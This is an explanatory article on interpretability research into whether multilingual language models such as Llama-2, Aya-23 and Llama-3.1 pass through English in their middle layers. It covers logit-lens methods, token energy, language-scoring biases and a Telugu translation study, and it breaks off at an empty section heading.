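# Do language models process low-resource languages through English? Evidence from decoding their middle layers

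## How the middle layers of a language model are read as words

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in many languages, usually after training on mostly English text. How such a model processes the other languages is an open question in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks. A popular answer is that the model internally translates the prompt into English, finds the answer in English, and finally translates it into the right language. In this account, English is a pivot language, the researchers' term for an intermediate language that is neither the language of the input nor that of the output.

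Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a technique that converts the numbers inside a model into words before the model has finished computing. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama-2, a family of openly available models from Meta. They found English words in the middle layers even when the prompt and the answer were both in other languages. Their main tests used French, German, Russian and Chinese, and Llama-2 was trained on billions of words or word pieces in each. It is less clear what happens with Telugu, Kashmiri, Swahili or Yoruba. A model trained on very little text in a language may never have learned to connect its words with English ones or with anything else.

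### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. All tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which contains 32,000 tokens in Llama-2.

For each token in the prompt the model looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 7 billion parameters (7B for short), each vector holds 4,096 numbers; in the largest, at 70B, it holds 8,192. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest. At every position in the text, a layer takes the vector it receives, computes an update from that vector and from the vectors at all earlier positions, and adds the update on:

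new vector = old vector + update

The hidden state at a given token position and layer is the vector that the model holds for that position after that layer. Each layer only adds to this vector, so its format stays the same throughout. In the 70B model, it consists of 8,192 numbers from layer 1 through layer 80.

The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the last position. It first normalizes this hidden state, rescaling it to a standard size, and then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector in the same space as the hidden state, and the product of the two is that token's score, which is high when the hidden state points in the direction of the row. These scores are the "logits" of the logit lens. Softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power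 of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

### Reading a layer before the end

Since a hidden state has the same format after every layer, nothing prevents a researcher from taking one out of the middle and running the output step on it early. That is the whole of the logit lens. For a hidden state h from any layer,

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

where norm is the model's own final normalization. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trace the method to a writer known as nostalgebraist, who tried it in 2020 on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and saw the readings move more or less steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. They also spell out what the shortcut omits. The model's real output depends on h plus the sum of all the updates that the remaining layers have yet to add, and the lens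 sets that sum to zero. A reading at layer 40 therefore shows which word would come out if the other 40 layers did nothing. Training never asked the model to have a sensible word ready at that point, and it is an empirical matter whether it does.

A toy model with a two-word vocabulary and two-dimensional hidden states shows the arithmetic. Its W_U row for the English token "flower" is (1, 0), and its row for 花, the Chinese word for flower, is (0.6, 0.8). The example omits normalization to keep the numbers simple.

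If a hidden state from the middle of the model is (3, 0), its score for "flower" is 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3, and its score for 花 is 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.77 for "flower" and 0.23 for 花. If the later layers then move the state to (1, 3), the score for "flower" drops to 1, the score for 花 rises to 0.6 + 2.4 = 3, and the probability of 花 becomes 0.88. Someone who looked only at the output would see a model writing Chinese and miss that the lens decodes the middle state as "flower".

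### The Llama-2 experiments

Many tokens belong to several languages, so a token alone doesn't always identify one. For example, "an" is a word in English and also appears in French and German. To avoid this ambiguity, Wendler and colleagues used three kinds of prompt, each with one obvious next word, and chose words that could not be mistaken for words in another language.

Some translation prompts listed four French words, each followed by its Chinese translation, and then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. Others used German or Russian words instead of French. The repetition prompts had the same layout, but each word was followed by itself, so the model only had to copy. The cloze prompts gave two solved examples and then a sentence with a blank, such as a description of something that people give as a present and that grows in gardens. GPT-4 wrote the cloze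 sentences in English, and the translation service DeepL translated them into the other languages.

The Chinese set contains 139 words, most of them nouns, that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. Because both words are single tokens, applying the lens to the hidden state at the last position of the prompt directly gives the probabilities of, for example, 花 and "flower" at each layer. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, since the other 31,998 tokens also receive some probability. The German, French and Russian sets contain 104, 56 and 115 words, excluding any that begin with the same token as their English counterparts.

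The curves looked much the same in all three sizes of Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B). In translation and cloze prompts with Chinese answers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one got any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word rose steeply. It then declined as the Chinese word slowly gained, overtook it, and rose sharply over the last five layers. In the translation prompts, the lens gave the source-language word, such as "fleur", zero probability throughout. The rise of the English word is striking because those prompts contained no English.

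The order was the same for German, French and Russian answers. The one exception in the main experiments was the Chinese repetition task, where the Chinese word rose with the English one or before it. The authors suspected that this was related to every Chinese test word having its own token. A smaller check on Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer, agreed with the Llama-2 results.

The authors also used entropy to measure how spread out each reading was. With 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits, reached when every token is equally likely. In the first half of the layers, entropy was around 14 bits, so the readings were close to uniform. In the middle layers that read as English, it fell to between 1 and 2 bits, roughly equivalent to a choice among two to four equally likely tokens, so these readings were quite definite.

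### Token energy and the concept space

Wendler and colleagues thought it too simple to conclude from these curves that Llama-2 translates into English, because of a second measurement that does not use probabilities. A hidden state can have a part that points towards the token vectors in W_U and a part at a right angle to all of them. Only the first part affects the scores, so the lens does not show the second, although later layers can still use it.

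Adding a third number to the toy model's vectors shows this. Let "flower" be (1, 0, 0) and 花 be (0.6, 0.8, 0). The hidden state (3, 0, 9) then has the same scores as (3, 0, 0), 3 for "flower" and 1.8 for 花, so the lens again gives "flower" a probability of 0.77. The 9 makes up most of the vector but has no effect on the reading.

Token energy is the authors' name for how close a hidden state lies to the token vectors. Write u for a token's row in W_U. For a hidden state h, the squared token energy is

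E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u) over all tokens) ÷ (average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of tokens)

where the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at a right angle. The division sets the scale: a state with E = 1 is as close to the tokens as the tokens are, on average, to one another. In the toy model, (3, 0, 0) has a token energy of 1, and (3, 0, 9) has one of about 0.32. With a real model the picture is a little blurred, because the 32,000 token vectors of Llama-2-70B do reach into every one of its 8,192 dimensions. They do so very unevenly, though. A quarter of the principal directions hold half of the variation among the token vectors, which leaves much room in directions that hardly matter for the next word.

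For translation into Chinese with the 70B model, the authors divided the 80 layers into three phases.

| Layers | Spread of the lens reading | Token energy | Language of the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits, almost uniform | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

The middle row matters most to the argument. Token energy stayed flat throughout the English phase and rose only when the model switched to Chinese. If the model had produced the English word during the English phase and then started afresh from it, the hidden states should have moved close to the English token vectors, and token energy should have risen in that phase. Most of what the hidden states contained in layers 41 to 70 had nothing to do with writing the next token, in English or any other language.

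Wendler and colleagues therefore proposed that these layers work in a "concept space", which represents meaning largely independently of language. On their account, the first phase assembles the meaning of the input, for instance by joining the tokens of a split word. In the second, the hidden state holds the concept together with other information, such as the context and the language the answer should be in. The third turns the concept into a particular word and drops whatever the next token does not need. They attribute the English words in the middle layers to the large share of English in the training data, which leaves the English token for a concept nearer to that concept than the Chinese token is. On this view, English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

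The two-word example fits this account if the first number represents the meaning "flower" and the second an instruction to write Chinese. The middle state (3, 0) then holds the meaning but no information about any language. The lens still prints an English word because the vector for "flower" lies along the meaning axis, while the vector for 花 lies off to one side. The lens can therefore produce an English word even when nothing in the hidden state is specifically English.

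The order of the lens readings in Llama-2 is a solid finding, but "concept space" is an interpretation of it, one that fits better than literal translation does. Token energy measures how much of a hidden state the lens misses, not what the missed part consists of. That part could be concepts, or it could be information that later layers need for other purposes. The paper acknowledges that little is understood about the structure of the space it proposes. The tasks were also very simple, each requiring the model to produce only one word.

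Later work has reproduced the English stage but found it weaker in some models. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, gave similar translation prompts to Llama-2-7B and to two models with broader multilingual ability, Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, again with English as neither the source nor the target. Llama-2 often gave the English word a fairly high probability across layers. The effect was weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus, where the target language became dominant at an earlier layer. They also stress that the "latent language" of a hidden state, meaning the language that a probe such as the logit lens assigns to it, is always inferred rather than observed.

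*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) adds up the probability of all function words that belong only to English, rather than using lists of correct answers. For prompts that go from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, the less widely used of the two written standards of Norwegian, that total rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. Because the source language was English, the English in the middle layers may have come from the prompt, so this is weaker evidence of a hidden pivot than results from French-to-Chinese prompts with no English in them.

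### What makes a language low-resource

The languages in the main Llama-2 experiments are small only relative to English. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's own paper on the models, the training data was 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Because the corpus contained two trillion tokens, those shares amount to 3.4 billion tokens of German and 2.6 billion of Chinese, as Wendler and colleagues point out. The Chinese part alone would fill about 26,000 books of 100,000 tokens each, enough for a model to learn a great deal of Chinese. German was the largest identified language after English, and *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) counts both German and Chinese as high-resource languages for Llama-2.

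Meta's table lists only languages that make up at least 0.005% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens. Estonian, Telugu, Kashmiri, Swahili and Yoruba are not among the 27 it names, so their exact shares are unknown. A further 8.38% of the data had no identified language. Part of it was program code, and some may have been text in unlisted languages.

"Low-resource language" has no agreed definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers on such languages and found that researchers applied the label using criteria including the amount of data, the number of speakers, the lack of software tools, and economic and political neglect. The amount of data was the most common criterion, but some researchers meant annotated data, others raw text, and others text available online. Two widely used schemes show how much definitions vary.

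*No Language Left Behind* (2022), a machine translation project, calls a language low-resource if fewer than one million sentence pairs with any of the project's other languages are publicly available. 150 of its 200 languages meet this definition. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts the world's languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by how many annotated datasets they have in two large catalogues and how many Wikipedia pages they have. German is in class 5, Hebrew in class 3, Swahili in class 2, and nearly 90% of languages are in class 0.

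Both schemes describe how well resourced a language is in general. For decoding middle layers, a low-resource language is one with little text in the training data of the model under study, and the two measures can differ. Hebrew has a strong presence on the web according to Joshi and colleagues, but it falls below the 0.005% threshold in Llama-2, and *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* classes it as extremely low-resource for that model. The same is true of Arabic in Llama-2, whereas the developers of BLOOM, another multilingual model, name Arabic in their description of the training data. Developers often do not publish each language's share of the training data, so researchers have to use a substitute, such as the classes of Joshi and colleagues, and the choice of substitute varies from study to study.

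In an appendix, Wendler and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on 99 words of Estonian, which is low-resource in this sense. With translation prompts, the model got the final Estonian word right much less often than it did for the larger languages, but as usual the correct English word appeared in the middle layers and Estonian only in the last ones. When the model only had to copy an Estonian word, Estonian overtook English already in the intermediate layers, as Chinese had done. On the cloze task, the model's success probability was 0% after the last layer, although the Estonian answer had slightly more than zero probability in the intermediate layers, where the lens decoded to English. Wendler and colleagues thought that accepting synonyms, or having people write the cloze sentences instead of GPT-4, might improve the score.

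This evidence comes from one small model and one language, Estonian, which is written in the Latin alphabet. The answers in the translation prompts were in Estonian, so those prompts show how Llama-2 produces Estonian words but little about how it processes Estonian input.

### Three predictions for low-resource input

The competing accounts predict different readings when a researcher applies the lens at every layer to a prompt containing a word or question in Telugu or Yoruba.

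- If the English stage is general, the correct English word should appear in the middle layers before the word in the output language does, as it did for French and German input. The model would have linked the Yoruba word to a concept, and the concept would lie closest to English.
- If the model relies on some other language that it knows better, for instance a related one or one in the same script, the correct word should appear first in that language.
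- If the model has no shared stage for this input, or none that the lens can pick up, no correct word should appear in the middle layers in any language. The final layers may still produce the right answer, or they may not.

The word "correct" is essential in all three cases because English tokens in the middle layers are poor evidence if they have nothing to do with the answer. The lens is biased towards some tokens regardless of the input, so a stray "the" at layer 20 may reflect only this bias. Belrose and colleagues measured the bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by comparing how often the lens and the final layer predict each token. In most layers the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size from another family, differed by 0.0068 bits.

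An absence of correct words in the middle layers is harder to interpret than either of the positive results. The simplest explanation, which may apply to the Estonian cloze task, is that the model did not understand the input and so had no concept to express. This is the likely cause if the final answer is also wrong. But if the final answer is right, the information must have passed through the middle layers in some form that the lens does not detect.

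One such form is the part of a hidden state at a right angle to the token vectors. In the three-number toy model, the state (0, 0, 9) scores 0 for both "flower" and 花, so the lens gives each 0.5 and favors neither. But the 9 might encode the meaning "flower" in a form shared by all the model's languages, which a later layer converts into a word. Llama-2 does something like this with high-resource languages too. In the first 40 layers of the 70B model, the lens finds almost nothing, but the later layers must build the correct answer from what those layers computed, either at the last position or at earlier positions, which the lens in these experiments did not read. A low-resource word might keep the model in such a state for more layers.

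The code can also change from layer to layer, so that a middle layer represents a word in directions different from those that W_U expects. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21, whereas their own tuned lens, which first passes each hidden state through a correction trained for that layer, did find them. (Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens on purpose, since its training could erase the English signal they were looking for.)

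*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) reports a similar gap in two much larger models, each with 32 billion parameters. Decoding with trained corrections ranked the model's final token first at about 20% of positions after the first layer. The logit lens, applied to the same layers, recovered almost nothing until the last phase of the computation. Some of those early hits probably follow from the current token alone, and the experiment did not examine low-resource languages. Still, the result means that a layer can hold a good deal of information about the next word even when the logit lens shows none.

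## How a decoded token is assigned to a language

The logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but no token has a language label, so researchers need a second step to convert these probabilities into a language such as English or Swahili. This step is trivial for single-token words such as 花 and "flower". Most words in low-resource languages consist of several tokens, and for them the choice of scoring method can determine which language scores highest.

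### Words in pieces

Developers fill a tokenizer's vocabulary with strings that are frequent in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while the tokenizer splits words of rarer languages into fragments. Wendler and colleagues counted how many of their test words are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary.

| Language | Test words | Single tokens | Share |
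|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 | 1% |

The Chinese share is 100% by design, and the French, German and Russian words are translations from the same list. The table therefore shows how Llama-2 splits a set of simple words, and the shares may differ in running text. Even with these simple words, Llama-2 splits all but one of the Estonian ones into multiple tokens.

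The problem is worse for languages whose script the vocabulary barely covers. When Llama-2's tokenizer has no token for a character, it represents the character by its bytes in UTF-8, the usual text encoding, using one token per byte. The Telugu word పువ్వు, "flower", has six characters of three bytes each, so a vocabulary with no Telugu characters would need 18 tokens for it.

Wendler and colleagues suspect that splitting affects the readings themselves, and not only on the Chinese repetition task. They remark that the detour through English seems weaker wherever a language has tokens of its own. This fits their idea of a concept space. The token "flower" can lie close to one concept, but a fragment that begins dozens of unrelated words cannot lie close to all their meanings. A middle layer that holds the concept may then read as English only because no other single token expresses it.

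Estonian fits less well because it has almost no single-token words, yet it still overtook English early on the copying task. Part of the reason may be that the scoring method favors words split into several tokens.

### Counting the first piece

Their method starts from the lens reading at the last position of the prompt and the correct word in each language, and it returns one probability per language. For a correct word w,

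P(language) = sum of P(t) over all tokens t that could begin w

For "flower", the sum includes prefixes such as "f", "fl" and "flow" as well as the full word, each with and without a leading space. For Chinese and Russian, it also includes the first byte of the word's encoding. A word split into four tokens is not at a disadvantage to a single-token word, because only its first token has to appear.

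But a first piece rarely identifies a word. The first byte of 花 is also the first byte of 4,095 other Chinese characters, and any probability on that byte counts towards 花. The problem is worse in Telugu, whose characters all begin with the same byte as those of Tamil, Thai and Devanagari, the script of Hindi. If a layer put 0.4 on that byte, the correct Telugu word, the correct Hindi word and every wrong word in either language would score at least 0.4.

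Related words cause the same trouble in Latin script. The French "photographier" and the English "photograph" share the token "photo", so a reading of "photo" would count for both languages. Wendler and colleagues therefore left such words out. The filter is sensible, but it can discard many unrelated words when a tokenizer cuts words into very short pieces, because sharing the first letter or two is then enough to exclude them. It also removes loanwords such as the Swahili "hospitali". A model with little Swahili training data may handle these words best, so a filtered test could underestimate its ability in Swahili.

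Another option is to keep only words that are single tokens in every language under study. This works for Chinese, but it would leave only one word for Estonian.

### Multiplying over the whole word

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) scored complete words, partly because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. It excluded pairs with identical spelling, but a pair such as 原則 and 原则, Japanese and Chinese for "principle", still begins with the same character, so only the second character distinguishes the two languages.

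Their procedure reads the first token's probability at the chosen layer, adds that token to the input, and repeats both steps for each remaining token in the word. The score is the product of these probabilities. It is more specific than a score based on the first token alone, but each additional token lowers it by multiplying it by a number below 1.

Suppose పువ్వు takes four tokens and a middle layer gives each of them a probability of 0.5 in turn. The same layer gives the single token "flower" a probability of 0.3.

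| Score | Telugu word | English word | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First piece only | 0.5 | 0.3 | Telugu |
| Product over the word | 0.0625 | 0.3 | English |
| Average per token | 0.5 | 0.3 | Telugu |

The hidden states are identical in all three rows. With the product, the English word scores almost five times as high as the Telugu word, although the layer gave the Telugu piece a higher probability at the only step where the two words were direct alternatives. If the Telugu word took 18 byte tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, its product would be about 0.000004, which would look like zero on a plot.

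The penalty also differs between models. Zhong and colleagues compared Llama-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, with two models for Japanese, Swallow (43,176 tokens) and LLM-jp (96,867 tokens). If many of the additional tokens are Japanese, as they probably are, Japanese answers need fewer pieces in those models and score higher for that reason alone. Some of the difference between the models could then come from the tokenizer rather than from what the middle layers represent.

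Averaging per token removes the penalty but biases the comparison in the other direction. Once the input contains the first piece of a Telugu word, the remaining pieces are often easy to predict from spelling, and a Telugu continuation is more likely. If a word's four pieces get probabilities of 0.02, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, their average is 0.68, far above the 0.3 for "flower", even though the layer gave only 0.02 to the first piece, when the language was still undecided. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the product, is lower, but at 0.35 it is still above 0.3.

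Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, adjusted their scores for length. They used multiple-choice questions, whose answers can be whole phrases, and compared each answer in the prompt's language with its English translation. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, the answers in the prompt's language scored higher from layer 22 onwards. In the 2B and 9B versions, English stayed ahead in the middle layers. All three sizes share a tokenizer, so the length adjustment cannot by itself explain why they differ. But it could affect the exact layer at which one language passes the other. Multiplying the token probabilities without adjusting for length would probably have made the prompt's language pass English at a later layer.

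### Synonyms and missing languages

A model may express the same concept with different words, such as "flower" or "blossom". *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds up the token probabilities of all listed synonyms in each of 13 languages. It also applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches.

A language's summed probability depends on how many words are listed for it. If every listed word gets a stray probability of 0.03, a language with five synonyms scores 0.15 and a language with one scores 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.1, only the first language appears in the results. Dictionaries tend to list more words for large languages. A word from a low-resource language that is split into several tokens, with little probability on each, is also more likely to fall below the cut-off.

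The test can also detect only the 13 languages on its list, which include Hindi, Finnish and Estonian but no African or Dravidian languages (Telugu and Tamil are Dravidian). If a model processed Telugu through Tamil, the test would show a weak signal for some listed language or nothing at all. So when the test finds no language in the middle layers, the model may still be using one that isn't on the list.

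### Giving decoded text to a classifier

Unlike the methods so far, language identification, the automatic classification of text by language, doesn't need a known answer, and it can also label wrong answers. The classifier takes a string decoded from a layer and returns either the most likely language or a probability for each language. Studies differ in how they obtain the string.

Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, decoded short texts from a layer one token at a time. At each step they recorded the layer's most probable token, then extended the input with the token from the model's final layer. They first compared the decoded text with lists of correct translations in 36 languages. If it matched none, they used the classifier from the *No Language Left Behind* project. They discarded its result if the language was not among the 36, because text from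 middle layers can be gibberish, to which a classifier will assign a more or less random language.

The discard rule removes only some of the gibberish, because some random labels will happen to be on the list. A match with the lists does not always identify the language either, because "animal" is a correct answer in English, French and Spanish.

Extending the input with the final layer's token also affects which words can appear. Suppose a middle layer represents the English word "butterfly", which takes two tokens, while the model's output will be in Marathi. Decoding the layer gives "butter" at the first step. At the next step, the input ends with the first token of the Marathi word, so "fly" may never appear, and the decoded text becomes a mixture that matches no list. A single-token word such as "cat" does not have this problem. The procedure is therefore better at finding intermediate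 words with few tokens, and in these models such words are often English.

*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to longer outputs. At each layer, it takes the top token at every position of a generated answer, joins these tokens into words, and gives each word to LangDetect, a program that compares the characters in a text with typical profiles for each language. It then averages the results over the words to get a probability for each language at each layer. *LinguaMap* argues that whole words avoid the ambiguity of tokens that several languages share. This holds if the tokens fit together, but in a middle layer the top tokens at neighbouring positions may belong to different words or languages, and the chance of a bad join grows with the number of tokens per word.

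By this measure, Qwen-3-32B leaned towards English from its early layers until shortly before the end, while BLOOM-7.1B showed no such bias. The BLOOM result shows that the method does not produce English automatically. The English labels in Qwen's early layers are harder to trust, because even an almost uniform distribution over tokens, like those from the first half of Llama-2, has a top token that a classifier will label. If most tokens in a vocabulary are English words or Latin-letter fragments, those labels will often be English.

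In *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, Ozaki and colleagues (2025) decoded the tokens at each layer and used the program langid.py to classify each one as Japanese, Chinese or English. For each language, they then computed a score from the latter half of the layers. The score is a weighted average of how much the token distribution changes from one layer to the next. It includes only steps into a layer where another language ranks first, and gives more weight to steps where the language being scored has a high probability. They took the language with the lowest score as the model's latent language, which need not be the most frequent one. The score is undefined for a language that ranks first in every layer, because there are no steps to average. The researchers acknowledge that other definitions might work better.

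They tested whether a stable latent language goes with better answers. They filled between 20% and 100% of the models' maximum input with distracting text in one of the three languages and compared the score with accuracy on translation and on questions about countries. The correlations ranged from −1.0 to 0.98, depending on the model and the languages, and they concluded that a consistent latent language is not always necessary for good performance.

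A few characters give a classifier little evidence of which language a token belongs to. Ozaki and colleagues left out translation between Japanese and Chinese because they could not clearly identify the language of the tokens. The same problem may have affected the results they kept. When Gemma 3 received Japanese questions with Japanese distracting text, the latent language was classified as Chinese at four of the five levels of distraction and English at the fifth. The model may really have favoured Chinese, but characters that both languages use would give the same result. The short list of labels would be a greater obstacle for low-resource languages. The only options are Japanese, Chinese and English, so a fragment of a Swahili word would almost certainly be labelled English.

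### Scripts, letters and function words

A coarser method adds up the probability of every token of a certain kind at each layer, without word lists or classifiers. Besides its sum over English function words, *Language Defaults Before Content* does this for tokens in a given script and for tokens with letters that only one of two languages uses. For example, Norwegian has æ and ø where Swedish has ä and ö.

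The authors adopted such measures because language identification can fail on short outputs in closely related languages. They asked a Gemma 3 model to translate from English into Kashmiri and ran its finished translations through fastText, a widely used classifier, which labelled 91.8% of them Hindi. It is unclear from this figure alone whether the model wrote Hindi or the classifier mistook Kashmiri for Hindi. If classifiers struggle with whole sentences, they will struggle more with fragments from a middle layer.

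Counting tokens by script works well for Telugu, which has its own script, but fails when the tokenizer splits characters into bytes, because a single byte often belongs to no particular script. It does not help with Swahili, which uses the same letters as English. A Latin-script token in a middle layer is also not necessarily English. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) found pieces of romanized words (words from other scripts spelled in Latin letters) in the last ten layers of the models it studied. It analyzed only those layers, partly because lens readings can be poorly calibrated in earlier ones.

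Function words point to English specifically. But Telugu and Swahili often use suffixes or prefixes where English uses separate words, so a similar list for either language would be short or made up of fragments that appear in all kinds of text. The measure is therefore more likely to detect English than a low-resource language. It also counts as English any stray "the" that the lens produces regardless of the input.

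### Which errors favour English

Several of these errors bias results towards English. Multiplying the probabilities of a word's pieces has the strongest effect, and cut-offs for small probabilities add to it. Longer synonym lists also favour English, as do label sets in which English is the only language written in Latin letters. Decoding along the final layer's tokens breaks up long intermediate words but leaves single-token English words intact.

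First-piece scores and per-token averages instead favour the language whose words are split into more pieces. Confusion between related languages favours the larger one, so Kashmiri is labelled Hindi, and a researcher could mistake this for a pivot through Hindi. Random labels on gibberish don't consistently favour one language, although they follow whichever script dominates the vocabulary.

For methods that start from a known answer, the number of pieces distorts the comparison between two languages but cannot make a correct English word appear where there was none. If a layer gives "flower" a score of 0.3 after a Telugu prompt, that score is the same under every scoring rule in the example above. The absence of a Telugu word beside it is much weaker evidence, particularly if the score is a product. When a low-resource answer overtakes English on its first piece or its per-token average,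 the result is convincing only if it also does so on the whole-word product.

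## Low-resource words as input in a translation test

The Llama-2 experiments did not establish what happens when the input is in a low-resource language. To test this, Bafna and colleagues gave two models the same 400 concepts in Spanish, Hindi and Telugu, changing only the input language. They asked the models to translate each word into 36 languages, then decoded the later layers with the logit lens.

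They wanted to explain why language models write badly in low-resource languages, and they divided the process into two stages. In the task-solving stage, the model finds the right concept in a form that depends little on the language of the answer. In the translation stage, the last few layers turn that concept into a word of the target language. Their "translation barrier hypothesis" is that the second stage causes much of the poor output. This translation stage is a step inside the model, distinct from the translation task in the prompt. With single words, task-solving requires little more than understanding the input word, so the experiment is a useful test of low-resource input.

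### The words, the languages and the models

The researchers asked ChatGPT for 200 English nouns, 200 verbs, 200 adjectives and 200 adverbs. They removed names, culturally specific terms and words missing from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. They then drew 100 words of each type and used Google Translate to translate them into the other 35 languages, including synonyms where it had any.

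They describe Spanish as a high-resource language, Hindi as mid-resource and Telugu as mid-to-low-resource. They also recorded whether each model's developers support the language, but they had no figures for the amount of Telugu in the training data. The models were Cohere's Aya-23-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 8 billion parameters. Both support Spanish and Hindi but not Telugu, which is not among the 23 languages in Cohere's *Aya 23 technical report*.

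The prompt was always in English, apart from the word to translate. It asked the model to translate the word from, say, Spanish to Marathi and to respond with a single word. The researchers then decoded the last ten of the model's 32 layers, because correct answers had emerged around there in preliminary checks. Including earlier layers gave similar results. They decoded multi-token words step by step, as described above.

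### Where a translation fails

The study rests on three measures.

- Intermediate accuracy is the percentage of words for which the text decoded from at least one layer before the last matches a listed translation. The match can be in any of the 36 languages except the source language.
- Final accuracy is the percentage of words for which the model's actual output matches a listed translation in the target language.
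- Translation loss proportion, or TLP, is the share of all failures that the researchers attribute to the second stage.

If I is the intermediate accuracy and F the final accuracy, both written as fractions, their formula for TLP comes to

TLP = (I − F) ÷ (1 − F)

Suppose a model translates 400 Spanish words into Marathi. For 320 of them, some earlier layer contains a correct word in English, French or another language, so I is 320 ÷ 400, or 0.8. The model writes the correct Marathi word for 100 of those 320 and for none of the other 80, so F is 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. It fails on 300 words, and for 220 of these an earlier layer contained a correct word in some language. TLP is 0.55 ÷ 0.75, or 73%. The other 80 count as failures of task-solving.

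The calculation assumes that every word the model translated correctly also had a match in an earlier layer. Each correct output without one would reduce the 220 by one. Such outputs must have been rare, because 92.6% of Aya-23's correct final answers and 91.6% of Llama-3.1's had also appeared at an earlier layer in a language other than the target. Bafna and colleagues take these high percentages as evidence that the two stages exist.

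TLP can be low even when the second stage fails almost completely, because the first stage may give it few correct concepts to work on. When Aya-23 translated from Telugu into Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, it found no correct concept for 74% of the 400 words. It found one for the other 104, but lost nearly all of them before the output. Even if it had lost all 104, TLP would have been only 26%.

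### Telugu input

In Aya-23, intermediate accuracy depended heavily on the input language. Averaged over the target languages, it was 84.6% for Spanish words and 76.1% for Hindi words, but 25.3% for Telugu words. For about three quarters of the Telugu words, no layer before the last contained a correct answer in any other language on the list.

Llama-3.1 showed no such collapse. Its intermediate accuracy was 69.4% for Telugu, not far below the 75.2% for Hindi, and accuracy for Spanish was somewhat higher than for Hindi. Its final accuracy also fell gradually, from 39.8% for Spanish to 33.7% for Hindi and 31.6% for Telugu. The layers followed much the same sequence for all three languages, with correct words in other languages appearing first and words in the target language later.

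As with the Estonian cloze task, the final answers help show whether the model lacked a shared stage for this input or did not understand it. Aya-23's final accuracy in translating from Telugu was low for every target language, including French, which it writes well. Bafna and colleagues conclude that the model does not understand the Telugu input.

A translation test cannot completely separate these explanations, though. A model might be able to use a Telugu word correctly in a Telugu sentence without having connected it to any other language. It would then fail every translation of that word, as would a model that could not use the word at all. Telling the two apart would take a task entirely in Telugu, such as choosing the word that fits a sentence. The 25.3% is therefore evidence that Aya-23 has weak links between Telugu words and the concepts it uses for other languages, but not that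 it has a separate way of processing Telugu.

The Llama-3.1 result is more informative about the main question because this model understood most of the words. The right concept appeared first as a word in a third language, as it did for Spanish, even though the model's developers don't list the input language as supported. This matches the first prediction in the opening section if many of those third-language words were English.

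The comparison between the models also helps to rule out bad Telugu words as the main reason for Aya-23's failures. Both models received the same words, and Llama-3.1 found the concept for 69.4% of them, so unusable words can account for at most about 31% of the list, whereas Aya-23 failed on 75%. Some of the words were odd, however. The Telugu input for "cliff" was క్లిఫ్ (*klif*), which is the English word in Telugu letters, and when the target was Italian, a layer near the end decoded to "clic".

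Aya-23 did worse even though it supports 24 of the 36 languages (counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately) and Llama-3.1 supports only 8. These figures count the languages in which developers tuned the models to follow instructions, but a model can learn other languages from the much larger body of text used for its initial training. According to *Self-Distillation for Model Stacking Unlocks* (2024), 5% of the 15 trillion training tokens of Llama 3, the preceding release, were not English. These 750 billion tokens covered more than 30 languages. It is unclear how much of this text was Telugu, but even a small fraction could have taught the model a few hundred common words. Llama-3.1 does not officially support Indonesian either, yet it handled Indonesian like a supported language, which fits this explanation.

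### English and the other intermediate languages

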